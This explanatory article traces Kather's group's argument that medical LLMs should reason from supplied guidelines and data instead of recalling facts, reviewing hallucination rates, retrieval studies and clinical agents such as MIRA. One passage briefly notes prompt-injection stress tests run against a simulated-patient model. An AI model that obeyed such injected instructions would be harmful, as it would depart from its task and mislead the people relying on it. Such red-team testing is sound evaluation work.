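# Jakob Nikolas Kather on using large language models as reasoning engines, not knowledge databases

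## What did the 2023 letter propose, and why distrust a model's memory for medical facts?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. People use LLMs to answer questions and carry out tasks. LLMs drew attention in medicine after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. A model can answer a medical question from its training alone, and the facts it can produce that way are its stored knowledge. It can also work from text or data that someone supplies with the question, such as a guideline passage or a laboratory result.

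Truhn, Reis-Filho and Kather (2023) argued for relying on supplied sources rather than a model's memory in *Large language models should be used as scientific reasoning engines, not knowledge databases*, a letter to *Nature Medicine* (volume 29, pages 2983–2984). According to Kather Lab's *Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, Jakob Nikolas Kather is professor of clinical AI at TU Dresden and a senior physician in medical oncology at the university hospital there. Daniel Truhn is a radiologist in Aachen, and Jorge Reis-Filho was then a pathologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York.

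The letter's thesis, as stated in its title and taken up in the group's later work, is that a model should draw conclusions from sources people give it (a "reasoning engine") and that nobody should rely on it to recall facts (a "knowledge database"). Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), including Truhn and Kather, cite the letter for this idea in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* and describe a system made up of a reasoning engine, a knowledge database and tools. The knowledge database is outside the model, in documents that people can read, date and replace.

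### How a model comes to hold facts

The argument against relying on a model's recall starts with how the model is trained. Truhn, Eckardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models and multimodal foundation models for precision oncology*, describe training as autoregressive, meaning that the model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. For a text made up of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the model assigns a probability to every possible token at each position t. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights to raise p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of the token that actually appears there, given the tokens before it.

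If the training text often pairs a drug with a certain dose, the model's weights make that dose more likely to follow the drug's name. The model "stores" the fact this way, with no separate entry for it and no record of the source document or its date. A model can also learn to produce a guideline's name, but it generates the name as likely text, just as it does the dose. Truhn, Eckardt and colleagues add that larger models pick up concepts behind the text that nobody explicitly trained them on. A reasoning engine needs that ability, which comes from the same training as the unreliable facts.

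An experiment on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, shows how much a model's memory differs from a database. *Putting reasons back into reasoning* recounts that GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but failed when researchers asked who her son was. A database could answer both questions from a single row linking mother and son. GPT-4's training text presumably contained the names far more often in one order than in the other, and the model learned them in that order.

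Recall therefore has four weaknesses. The group states most of them, though not all in the same paper.

The best-known problem is hallucination, when a model makes a plausible statement that is false or has no support in its sources. Training rewards likely wording, so the model still produces a fluent sentence where the training text was thin or contradictory. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, point out that medical hallucinations are harder to spot than most because they use the right clinical terms and seem logical. Kather's group names hallucination as a major limitation in both its 2023 review of the field and the 2025 oncology paper.

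Stored facts also go out of date, because medicine keeps changing after a model's training text ends. The group made this point in 2023, when it called the models' knowledge "static". Kim and colleagues treat outdated references as a separate category of medical hallucination. This seems right, since an obsolete recommendation, unlike an invented one, was once correct. A doctor who trained a few years ago may find it familiar and so be less likely to question it.

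Another problem is that models often generate content without authoritative sources, and clinicians have trouble verifying it, according to the survey *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026). Ferber and colleagues, from Kather's group, say an advantage of their system is that it returns the exact original guideline text, which allows quick fact-checking.

Finally, correcting knowledge stored in a model means retraining it. Ferber and colleagues object that the developers of a single all-purpose medical model would have to retrain parts of it on new data to keep up with new treatment guidelines, whereas a hospital using an outside document collection can replace the outdated document.

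The most serious of these weaknesses is that a doctor can't check what the model recalls. Better training can make hallucination rarer, and more frequent training can keep the facts more current, but even if a model recalled every fact correctly, the doctor would have no way to tell.

### One treatment question, asked twice

For example, in the group's 2023 review, *The future landscape of large language models in medicine*, Clusmann, Kolbinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, the role of a doctor on a surgical ward. They asked what the doctor should do immediately for a patient who has just had an operation and shows symptoms of ileus, a condition in which the bowel stops moving its contents along. The bowel muscle may have stopped working, or something may be blocking the bowel (mechanical ileus), and the difference matters a great deal.

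GPT-3.5 listed eight measures. The third was a prokinetic agent, a drug that stimulates the bowel, "such as metoclopramide or erythromycin", to "help move the blockage through the intestine". Clusmann and colleagues note that prokinetic agents can be fatal in patients with mechanical ileus. The danger isn't apparent from the answer, because the drugs are real and do what it claims. A doctor who doesn't already know the danger has to check elsewhere to catch the error, so the model hasn't saved them that work.

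Now suppose the ward's software gives the model the same question along with this invented guideline passage: "March 2023. Exclude mechanical obstruction by imaging before giving any prokinetic drug." A model that reasons properly from the passage should advise withholding the prokinetic until a scan has ruled out a blockage, and it should cite the passage so the doctor can check it.

| What the doctor wants to know | Answer from memory | Answer with the passage supplied |
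|---|---|---|
| Where the advice comes from | No document to open | The passage itself |
| How old it is | No way to tell | The date on the guideline |
| Whether the source supports it | Nothing to compare it with | Read the passage against the answer |
| Whether it fits this patient | Only the doctor's own knowledge | The passage sets a condition, and the scan settles it |

Supplying a passage doesn't guarantee a good answer. The guideline may be wrong or old, the software may have fetched a passage about a different condition, or the model may misread the passage. But a person with the passage in front of them has a fair chance of noticing these faults.

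The same example also partly weakens the letter's case. Clusmann and colleagues put the question to the newer GPT-4, again without any source, and could not reproduce the mistake. From memory alone, GPT-4 listed an examination, laboratory tests and imaging, nothing by mouth, intravenous fluids, possibly a tube to decompress the stomach, and pain management. If better models corrected such errors often enough, much of the worry about recall would fade. Even then, a doctor who saw only one of the two answers could not tell from the answer itself whether it was the dangerous one, because both models produced a confident numbered list.

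### The opposite bet: Galactica

A year before the letter, researchers at Meta tried to build more or less what its title rejects. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) presented a model that could "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge", and said their ultimate vision was a single neural network for scientific tasks. They trained it on a curated collection of 106 billion tokens. Some 48 million papers supplied 83% of these, and the rest included reference works, code and scientific databases. They also trained the model to predict from its weights which paper a given passage should cite. By their measurements, it did this better than search methods tuned for the purpose, which they took as a sign that a model's memory might replace storing and retrieving documents.

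Taylor and colleagues argued for storing knowledge in a model's weights. A search engine returns separate documents that someone still has to read and put together. A model holds everything in one place, so it might connect findings from papers that no single person would read side by side. Taylor and colleagues granted that this also makes storage in weights less reliable, because a model may blend separate pieces of information into a hallucination.

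Galactica's results were strong for 2022, but not accurate enough for anyone who wanted facts. It scored 68.2% on a test of recalling equations, compared with 49.0% for the latest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, yet it still got nearly a third of the equations wrong. It scored 52.9% on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, which was a record at the time.

Taylor and colleagues conceded much that supports the letter's position. They called updating a network's knowledge an open research question and expected that even larger models would need retrieval for fine-grained facts, such as the sequence of a particular protein. Drug doses and guideline thresholds seem similarly fine-grained. But unlike the letter, they thought a growing share of scientific knowledge would move into the weights as training and retraining became cheaper. In medicine, Singhal and colleagues (2023), in *Large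 language models encode clinical knowledge*, pointed to several studies in which models could act as "implicit knowledge bases", but also warned of a significant risk of hallucination.

### What the group thought in 2023

The review by Clusmann and colleagues, with Kather as senior author, is less blunt than the letter's title. They credited ChatGPT with substantial medical knowledge and cited its good results in medical licensing exams. But they warned that models hallucinate and that no mechanism existed to ensure correct output, which substantially limited clinical use because errors could be fatal. They listed possible remedies, including adding facts from databases to the model's architecture and detecting harmful outputs before they reach the user, and judged that developers had made too little use of them. They also wrote that models with real-time updates and greater factual accuracy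 would be substantially more valuable as sources of current evidence. The group was therefore objecting to the models available at the time, and could imagine using better ones as sources.

Kather was also cautious in public. The slides for a lecture on AI in cancer medicine, *Dr. KI statt Dr. med.?* (Kather, 2023), follow a slide of knowledge questions for GPT-4 with the disclaimer that it "should not be used for clinical decision making".

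Two details in the review complicate the division between reasoning and recall. In another test, Clusmann and colleagues asked for corrections to a paragraph that wrongly said that microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some tumours, occurs only in colorectal cancer. GPT-3.5 tidied the grammar and kept the false claim, while GPT-4 corrected both. The error was in the supplied text, so a model needed stored knowledge to catch it. The review also considers how medical students might use the models. Clusmann and colleagues were fairly relaxed about students no longer memorising facts they can look up, and compared this to the arrival of calculators in mathematics teaching. But they saw a danger in students handing over medical reasoning to the models, which is the use that the letter's title proposes.

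### How common medical hallucination is now

Recall has improved since GPT-3.5, but it still fails badly on exact details. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested three models in March 2026 with web search switched off. They asked each model for ten recent references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and strokes. The prompt told the models to answer only from training data and not to make anything up. Two specialists, who did not know which model had produced each reference, then searched for all 300 in the usual databases.

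They found an error in 165 of the references (55.0%), and 85 (28.3%) did not exist. The first figure includes slips as small as a misspelt author's name, so the second is more telling. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8 of its 100 references, GPT-5.3 invented 27 and Grok-4 invented 50. Performance also varied widely between topics. Grok-4 made no errors on raised pressure in the skull that resists treatment, but got all ten references wrong on the monitoring of brain function. A doctor who had tried the model only on the first topic would have wrongly expected it to be reliable on the second.

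References are probably close to a worst case, since every author, year and page number has to be right. Ordinary answers contain fewer errors. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* found hallucinations in 16 of 120 answers (13.3%), and clinicians rated none of the answers above a low safety risk. GPT-5.4 Thinking had no hallucinations in 24 answers and DeepSeek-V3.2 had nine. A slightly different version of DeepSeek had done best in the citation test, so the ranking of models depends on the task. The 2026 scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* covered 21 sources but did not pool their hallucination rates, because the studies differed too much in design and in what they counted as a hallucination.

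The usual tests may also undercount errors. Many medical benchmarks now use another model to score answers against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain or avoid. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took answers from OpenAI's model o3, had a second model insert one clinical error into each, and scored both versions against the same rubric. The score often did not change. In one case the inserted error was a dose a hundred times too high. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would alter the diagnosis or the treatment.

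Farrow and colleagues also studied what makes a rubric work, using 490 pairs of correct and hallucinated answers. They measured how often the correct answer scored higher, counting ties as half, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On the hardest pairs, the most detailed rubrics reached 0.792. Without the criteria that check specific medical facts, the figure fell to 0.662, and the share of tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. Like the doctor on the surgical ward, the marking model seems to have done far better when given the relevant fact in writing.

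## Do answers improve when the model is given the sources?

Answers usually improve, but how much depends heavily on the question and the model. In the ileus example, someone had already picked out the right guideline passage, but a hospital's guidelines run to thousands of pages, so software has to find the passage first. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a document collection for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model before it answers.

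### How retrieval works

In *RadioRAG*, Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2024) describe a typical system, which answers radiology questions using the online reference work Radiopaedia. Kather and Truhn are co-authors, and the paper cites their 2023 letter for the idea of using LLMs as reasoning engines.

The software cuts each article into passages of 1,000 tokens. Neighbouring passages share 200 tokens, which makes it less likely that a cut separates a rule from its exception. An embedding model, which is a separate neural network, then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The same network turns the question into a vector, and the software scores every passage by its cosine similarity to the question:

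cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. To get q · p, we multiply each number in q by the number in the same position in p and add up the results. ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little to do with each other.

In practice, vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the question about the ileus patient has the vector q = (2, 1, 2) and the collection holds three passages. All the vectors have length 3, so each passage's score is q · p divided by 3 × 3 = 9, where p is the passage's vector.

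| Passage | Vector | q · p | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude obstruction before giving a prokinetic | (2, 2, 1) | 8 | 0.89 |
| Doses of metoclopramide, a prokinetic | (2, −1, 2) | 7 | 0.78 |
| Care of the surgical wound | (−1, 2, 2) | 4 | 0.44 |

RadioRAG gives the model the three best passages along with the question and tells it to answer in one sentence or say that it doesn't know. Many systems also have the model cite the passage behind each statement.

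If the hospital had never loaded the first passage, the metoclopramide passage would rank first with a seemingly good score of 0.78, and the model would receive dosing advice for a drug that could kill this patient if the bowel is blocked. Cosine similarity measures whether two texts are about similar things, not whether a passage answers the question, so a wrong passage can also outrank the right one when both are in the collection. Even when the right passage ranks first, the model may misread it.

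### The oncology guideline test

The group's first direct test of retrieval was *GPT-4 for Information Retrieval and Comparison of Medical Oncology Guidelines* (Ferber, Wiest and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2024), with Kather as senior author. The researchers asked GPT-4 about managing pancreatic cancer, metastatic colorectal cancer and liver cancer, with and without passages from the guidelines of the American and European oncology societies, and graded each statement in its answers.

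With retrieval, 184 of 218 statements were correct (84%), compared with 93 of 163 (57%) without it. Retrieval cut the share of wrong statements from 25% (41) to 5% (10) and the share of inaccurate ones from 18% (29) to 11% (24). It seems to have been better at preventing outright errors than at getting the details right.

In a post on X, reproduced in OncoDaily's *GPT-4 API to answer medical oncology questions based on guidelines* (2024), Kather wrote that with RAG, LLMs "are very good at medical decision-making in oncology". The test supports a narrower claim, because treatment decisions also depend on the patient's other illnesses, test results and wishes, not just on guidelines. The answers were also graded against the same documents that GPT-4 was given in one condition and not in the other. That is still a fair test for a tool meant to report what guidelines recommend, and GPT-4 failed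 it when relying on memory.

### Radiology questions

The radiology results were more mixed. In April 2024, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested six models on 80 questions built from cases published by the Radiological Society of North America. Each question described the patient and the scan in text only, and usually asked for the most likely diagnosis.

Only two models improved by a statistically significant amount. GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 66% to 74%, and Mistral AI's open model Mixtral 8x7B rose from 65% to 76%. GPT-4, which scored highest without sources, went from 78% to 79% by answering one more question correctly. The small version of Meta's Llama 3 also answered one more question correctly, the large version answered two more, and the small Mistral-7B did not improve.

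The models might have seen the published cases in training, so a radiologist wrote 24 new questions. Every model did better on these with retrieval. Mistral-7B rose from 46% to 71%, while GPT-4 again answered just one more question correctly. Sources would plausibly help more with material the models had not seen, but 24 questions are too few to be confident of this.

The paper's supplement helps explain the remaining errors. The software found relevant articles for 58 of the 80 published cases. GPT-4 with retrieval got 17 questions wrong, and in 12 of those the retrieved text was irrelevant. Mistral-7B got 36 wrong, 20 of them despite having relevant text. Better search would therefore have been the most useful improvement for GPT-4, while Mistral-7B mainly needed to make better use of the text it was given.

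One case shows how a bad search can mislead a model. A 15-year-old boy had scoliosis (a curved spine), frequent nosebleeds and a nodule in the right lung. The expected answer was a pulmonary varix, a widened vein in the lung. The software focused on the scoliosis and retrieved a passage about its causes. GPT-4 replied that the text did not contain enough information, while the larger Llama 3 diagnosed neurofibromatosis, a genetic disorder that can curve the spine. Without any sources, both models had named an inherited disorder that causes nosebleeds and abnormal blood vessels in the lung, which was also wrong by the answer key but much closer. GPT-4's refusal scored zero, the same as a wrong diagnosis, although a doctor would surely prefer it to a confident wrong diagnosis.

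According to the published abstract of *RadioRAG*, the system reduced hallucinations for all models, to between 6% and 25%. Those rates count wrong answers given even though the retrieved text was relevant, so they have no direct equivalent for a model answering without retrieval. The abstract also reports a fourfold increase in response time.

### Searching in several steps

A single search often fails on a question with several parts, as it did for the boy with scoliosis. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025) tried a more thorough method on the same 104 questions, now in multiple-choice form. Truhn, but not Kather, co-wrote this study.

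Their software searches Radiopaedia separately for each possible answer and refines the search if needed. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, helps write up the evidence for and against each option, with citations. The model being tested reads this summary and chooses an answer. Across 25 models, average accuracy was 67% without sources, 69% with an ordinary single search and 75% with the multi-step method.

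| Model | No sources | Single search | Multi-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 47% | 51% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 55% | 59% | 71% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71% | 75% | 81% |
| Mistral Large | 72% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 76% | 76% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 79% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 80% | 88% |
| o3 | 86% | 85% | 88% |

The small models gained the most. MedGemma, which Google had already trained further on medical material, gained ten points, so the sources still helped a model with medical training. Wind and colleagues conclude that very large models changed little. That fits o3 and DeepSeek-R1 but seems too strong for GPT-5, which answered seven more questions correctly, and for DeepSeek-V3, which answered ten more. Neither gain was statistically significant, but with only 104 questions, a useful improvement can easily fall short of significance.

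A later study suggests that some strong models do benefit, so the 2024 impression that the best model has almost nothing to gain doesn't hold in general. In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), again with Truhn but not Kather, gave 34 models the same written summaries for 169 questions. Accuracy rose significantly for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 82% to 91%, and for GPT-5.2, from 79% to 87%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rise from 85% to 88% was not significant, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 88% to 84%.

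Farajiamiri and colleagues also compared the methods on 15 of the models. An ordinary search made the models' answers agree more often, but did not significantly raise the share that were correct. The structured summaries raised both agreement and the share of correct answers. On 11 of the 169 questions, however, the summaries strengthened a majority for a wrong answer, so a hospital that checked one model against another would have been falsely reassured when they agreed.

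The multiple-choice format probably inflates the multi-step method's scores. The correct diagnosis is always one of the options, so the software is certain to search for it, whereas a radiologist looking at a new scan has no such list.

### Which questions benefit

Other groups have found both small and large gains. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, tested five open models on ten biomedical question sets, with four search methods and four document collections. Retrieval typically added only one or two percentage points, and the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of search method or collection. They attribute the small gains to the models' limited ability to use the evidence. But in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, a test on German guidelines for diseases of the brain's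 blood vessels, GPT-4o-mini went from 20.0% correct without the guidelines to 57.6% with them. The remaining errors came mainly from failing to find the relevant passage.

The type of question probably explains much of the difference. A guideline question is often about one recommendation, which the model may not have learned and the document states outright. An exam question more often requires the model to combine a patient's findings, and the model may already have learned the textbook facts it needs. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) offers both explanations for its own result. Textbook passages did not significantly improve a small model's score on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, while switching to a version trained on medical material added 6.8 points.

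That result favours stored knowledge, at least in small models. *MRAG* (2026) suggests the opposite for a larger one. Retrieval raised the average scores of every model in that benchmark. The medical model Meditron beat the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B on multiple-choice questions without retrieval, but Qwen scored higher on all three groups of tasks with it, apparently because it was better at following instructions and using the retrieved text in its reasoning. This is close to what one would expect from the 2023 letter, since the model that used the documents better scored higher once both had them.

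Sources can also make an answer easier to check without making it more accurate. In *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, health professionals rated answers to 100 patient questions about eye conditions. Retrieval raised the average score for attributing claims to evidence from 1.86 to 2.48, but lowered the accuracy score from 3.52 to 3.23. Results were better in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, which used questions from a German guideline for oral and maxillofacial surgery. Retrieval cut hallucinated content from 42% to 4%, as counted by an automated judge, although the strongest models became little or no more accurate.

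### Sources or reasoning?

All these comparisons measure how much a model's answers improve when it is given documents. They are much weaker evidence of how well the model reasons from those documents, although the letter's argument depends on that too. In the multi-step study, some of the gain came from the supporting software, which divided up the problem and set out the evidence before the tested model saw it.

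The documents helped even when no LLM chose the answers. In *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering* (2025), the preprint of the multi-step study, a radiologist got 51% of the 104 questions right unaided and 68% with the software's summaries. Having seen the questions before may have helped a little, but the 17-point gain suggests that the summaries contained useful information.

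A correct answer doesn't show that a model used the sources it was given. The radiologist who reviewed the 104 summaries judged only 48 relevant, rejecting any that contained incorrect or off-topic material. GPT-5 answered 92 questions correctly, including 47 whose summaries the radiologist had rejected. Some of those summaries may still have contained a useful clue, but Wind and colleagues think that strong models often relied on knowledge from their training instead, which the letter warned against.

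The 48 questions with relevant summaries come closest to testing reasoning, because a model that got one wrong had been given good evidence. GPT-5 missed three and o3 missed two. Qwen 2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, missed 27. The preprint describes some models settling on a familiar diagnosis without checking it against the evidence, and others reading each finding correctly but failing to combine them. However, a model that remembered the diagnoses could still have answered all 48 correctly without using the summaries.

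## How did the group move from retrieval to agents that use tools?

Retrieval supplies general medical knowledge, but treatment also depends on facts about the patient, and some of those aren't recorded until someone measures a scan or examines a tissue sample. In the 2025 oncology paper, Ferber and colleagues complained that retrieval alone turns LLMs into "mere information extraction tools". They wanted a model to work out which facts about a patient it needed and then obtain them, so they built an agent. An agent is a system in which a model chooses which tools to call and uses the results to decide what to do next. A tool is an outside program, such as a calculator, a database query or an image analyser.

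They presented the results as support for the 2023 letter's idea of "reasoning engines". But an agent's task is harder than the letter's title suggests, because the agent has to detect that a fact is missing before it can reason from it. In the ileus example, someone had already given the model the right passage.

### The oncology agent

The agent combined GPT-4 with a document collection and a set of tools. The collection held about 6,800 items from six sources, including the medical reference work UpToDate and the guidelines of the American, European and German oncology societies.

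Several of the tools worked on images. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images wrote reports on CT and MRI scans, and MedSAM, a program that outlines structures in medical images, measured tumours. The group's own image models estimated from a tissue slide whether a tumour had microsatellite instability or a mutation in the KRAS or BRAF gene, any of which can affect the choice of drugs. The agent could also use a calculator, search Google and the literature index PubMed, and query OncoKB, a database of cancer mutations and the drugs that target them.

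GPT-4 read the case and chose which tools to call, but the software searched the documents every time. GPT-4 then used the case and the tool results to split the question into up to 12 smaller ones. For each one, the software fetched the 40 most similar passages, and a second model re-sorted them and kept ten. The re-sorting is meant to push down passages that resemble the question but don't answer it, such as one about a drug that is not approved for a type of lung cancer when the question asks which drug is. Finally, GPT-4 wrote a reply with a citation for every sentence or two and compared its statements with the cited passages.

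The agent had two scans of an invented patient, G, taken on different dates, and a case description that gave the tumour's location. GPT-4 sent both scans to MedSAM, which returned the tumour's area in each. GPT-4 then used the calculator to compare the areas and found that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14.

RECIST, the standard criteria for judging how a tumour responds to treatment, use diameter rather than area. If the tumour kept its shape, its diameter grew by a factor of the square root of 2.14, or about 46%. Under RECIST, a 20% increase generally counts as progression.

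Both areas came from the scans, not from GPT-4's training. GPT-4 had to recognise that the question required a comparison, put the images in date order and interpret the ratio. An error by MedSAM would have carried over into the conclusion, and the group had no expert outlines to check MedSAM's measurements against. Each scan was also a single slice, so the tumour's measured area could change if the two slices were at different levels, even if the tumour had not changed.

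For two patients, the image models' results conflicted with the mutations recorded in the case description. The agent pointed this out, recommended further genetic testing and outlined treatments depending on what the testing showed.

### What the 20 cases showed

Ferber and colleagues wrote 20 fictional cases, mostly of digestive system cancers, and four clinicians with oncology expertise graded the agent's work.

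| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Required tool calls made successfully | 56 of 64 (87.5%) |
| Statements that were correct | 223 of 245 (91.0%) |
| Statements that were wrong but not harmful | 16 of 245 (6.5%) |
| Statements that were potentially harmful | 6 of 245 (2.4%) |
| Citations that supported the statement | 194 of 257 (75.5%) |
| Expected points covered | 95 of 109 (87.2%) |

The 91% is a share of statements, although the paper's abstract and TU Dresden's press release, *AI agents for oncology* (2025), both describe it as a share of cases. The 20 answers averaged about 12 statements each and contained 22 faulty statements in total. If the errors were spread evenly, almost every patient's answer had at least one.

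The citation figure is the most worrying for the letter's argument, which depends on doctors being able to check a model's sources. Of the 63 failed citations, 59 pointed to irrelevant text and four to text that conflicted with the statement. Doctors could discover this by opening the cited passage, but the presence of a citation would falsely reassure those who didn't open it.

The agent covered 87.2% of the 109 points that the researchers expected, such as a specific combination of drugs, while GPT-4 alone covered only 30.3%. But GPT-4 alone had neither the documents nor the tools. It had to answer questions about a tumour's growth without being able to measure the tumour, which even perfect recall of every guideline would not have solved, and in some cases it replied that it could not solve the problem. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the documents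 and how much from the tools. Ferber and colleagues could have separated the two by also testing GPT-4 with only the tools and with only the documents.

Other models did far worse as the agent's reasoning engine. Meta's Llama-3 70B completed 39.1% of the required tool calls, and Mixtral 8x7B completed 7.8%. Llama-3 ran calculations on meaningless values and made up tumour locations, while Mixtral often did not call the tools. Yet Mixtral had gained 11 points from retrieval in the group's radiology test, so a model can make good use of a passage it is given and still be poor at using tools to get the information it needs.

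The oncology agent also depended on tools that people had chosen and connected by hand. In *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (2025), Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues tried to automate that work. Their system, ToolMaker, takes a scientific paper with published code, installs the code and writes a function that lets another agent use it. It then runs the function, diagnoses any errors and rewrites it until the output looks plausible. ToolMaker correctly completed 12 of 15 tasks, most of them medical. Wölflein and colleagues preferred existing code to tools written from scratch partly because privacy rules often prevent an agent from accessing the necessary patient data.

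### MIRA, an agent in a simulated hospital record

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) presented the group's next clinical agent, MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action). The researchers tested it on 574 past emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. The cases covered eight diagnoses, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pancreatic cancer.

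MIRA ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had 11 tools. Its planning tool used o1-preview, an OpenAI model built for longer reasoning. MIRA began with little more than the patient's main complaint. A second LLM played the patient and used the documented history to answer questions. MIRA had to request everything else, and when it ordered a test, the simulated record returned the real patient's result. For appendicitis, for example, it typically took a history, made a plan, requested physical examination findings, ordered blood tests and then imaging, started medication, requested the operation and admitted the patient.

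Hospital software identifies each test by a code, and a model working from memory could invent one. MIRA's software prevented this with token masking, which blocks any token that would lead to an invalid code. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a blood test that doesn't exist, 0.3 to haemoglobin and 0.2 to creatinine. Masking removes the first option and rescales the others so that they add up to 1:

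haemoglobin: 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6

creatinine: 0.2 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.4

MIRA could still order the wrong test, but it couldn't order one that didn't exist. For operations and other procedures, which have more than 80,000 codes, it used vector search on an index of their descriptions, much as RAG searches guidelines.

MIRA reached the correct diagnosis in 88.9% of 574 cases, doing best on appendicitis (98.6%) and worst on pneumonia (72.4%). Physicians worked through 311 of these cases using the same simulated patient and diagnostic tools. On those 311, MIRA was right in 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a mixed group of four residents and two board-certified physicians.

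MIRA also gathered more information, requesting about 51% of the blood tests in the original records, compared with 28% for the board-certified physicians and 35% for the mixed group. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out that the additional information could explain MIRA's higher accuracy. Ferber and colleagues stress that MIRA ordered only about half as many of these tests as the hospital had, and no more imaging than the physicians. That answers the worry about waste but not Xing's point, since MIRA's ten-point lead over the board-certified physicians may come from gathering more information as well as from reasoning better about it.

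A study of blood cancers also suggests that models do better when they request more of the available patient data. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult cases in three rounds, and the models had to request patient data one item at a time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%. The share of available data that a model obtained was the strongest predictor of its accuracy, with a correlation of 0.69. This share fell from about 57% in the first two rounds to 26% in the last, when the genetic results that guide treatment became available.

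Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is a failure to seek information, not a lack of medical knowledge. The correlation doesn't prove this, since better models may be better at both requesting data and interpreting it. Some of the errors look like problems with knowledge or its use. Models often named the right broad disease but not its full subtype under the current classification. Supplying the classification might have helped.

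### The main limits of the MIRA study

MIRA never treated a real patient. The simulated patient's answers came from notes that doctors had already organized, so they were probably clearer than what people say in an emergency department. The simulated patient never revealed the diagnosis prematurely when Ferber and colleagues sent it 880 adversarial prompts, including prompt injections (instructions hidden in a model's input that make it depart from its task). These attacks did not target MIRA.

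The models may also have seen MIMIC-IV in training. Ferber and colleagues think this unlikely because access requires registration, but they accept that the results could be an upper bound. The cases covered only eight conditions, and the team excluded patients whose records lacked essential information, which doctors in a real emergency department can't do.

It is also unclear which parts of MIRA produced its results, because the study did not test them separately, as The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* notes. The article also reports that newer models have overtaken GPT-4o and o1-preview. A stronger model might need less help with planning, but it would still need the connection to the hospital record, because today's blood results aren't in its training data.

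### Facts about the patient and knowledge about medicine

MIRA fits only half of the letter's proposal. It obtained facts about the patient from outside its models, but Ferber and colleagues gave it no way to look up guidelines or research, so its knowledge of treatment came from its models' training.

| | Oncology agent (2025) | MIRA (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the patient | Case description, scans and tissue slides | Conversation, examination and test results |
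| Knowledge about treatment | Guidelines, OncoKB and web searches, plus the model's memory | The model's memory |
| Sources for the advice | Cited passages | No guideline passages |
| Test cases | 20 fictional patients | 574 real past cases |

The difference matters in a decision such as whether to admit someone with pneumonia. Doctors often use the CURB-65 score, which gives one point each for confusion, raised urea in the blood, a breathing rate of at least 30 a minute, low blood pressure and an age of at least 65. An invented patient who is 70, takes 31 breaths a minute and has no other risk factors would score 2, which is usually a reason to consider hospital care. If a model had learned the breathing threshold as 35, it would calculate a score of 1 and might recommend sending the patient home. The error would come from its stored knowledge, even though all its facts about the patient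 were correct.

MIRA used CURB-65 and a similar score for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), although nobody had supplied the scores or told it to use them. In a separate test with 80 constructed cases, it admitted all 38 patients who needed admission and, erring toward caution, nine of the 42 who could have gone home.

MIRA's recalled knowledge of drug treatment was also good. It followed guideline recommendations on medication 35 percentage points more often than the board-certified physicians and 36 points more often than the mixed group. The comparison covered seven diseases and included only cases that both MIRA and the physicians had diagnosed correctly. Another LLM graded the treatment against the guidelines, and a physician who checked a sample agreed with 94.5% of its judgements. Some of the gap may be because physicians entered fewer orders in the simulation than they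 would on a ward. Even so, the result weakens the letter's case against relying on recall, at least for common emergencies with well-known guidelines.

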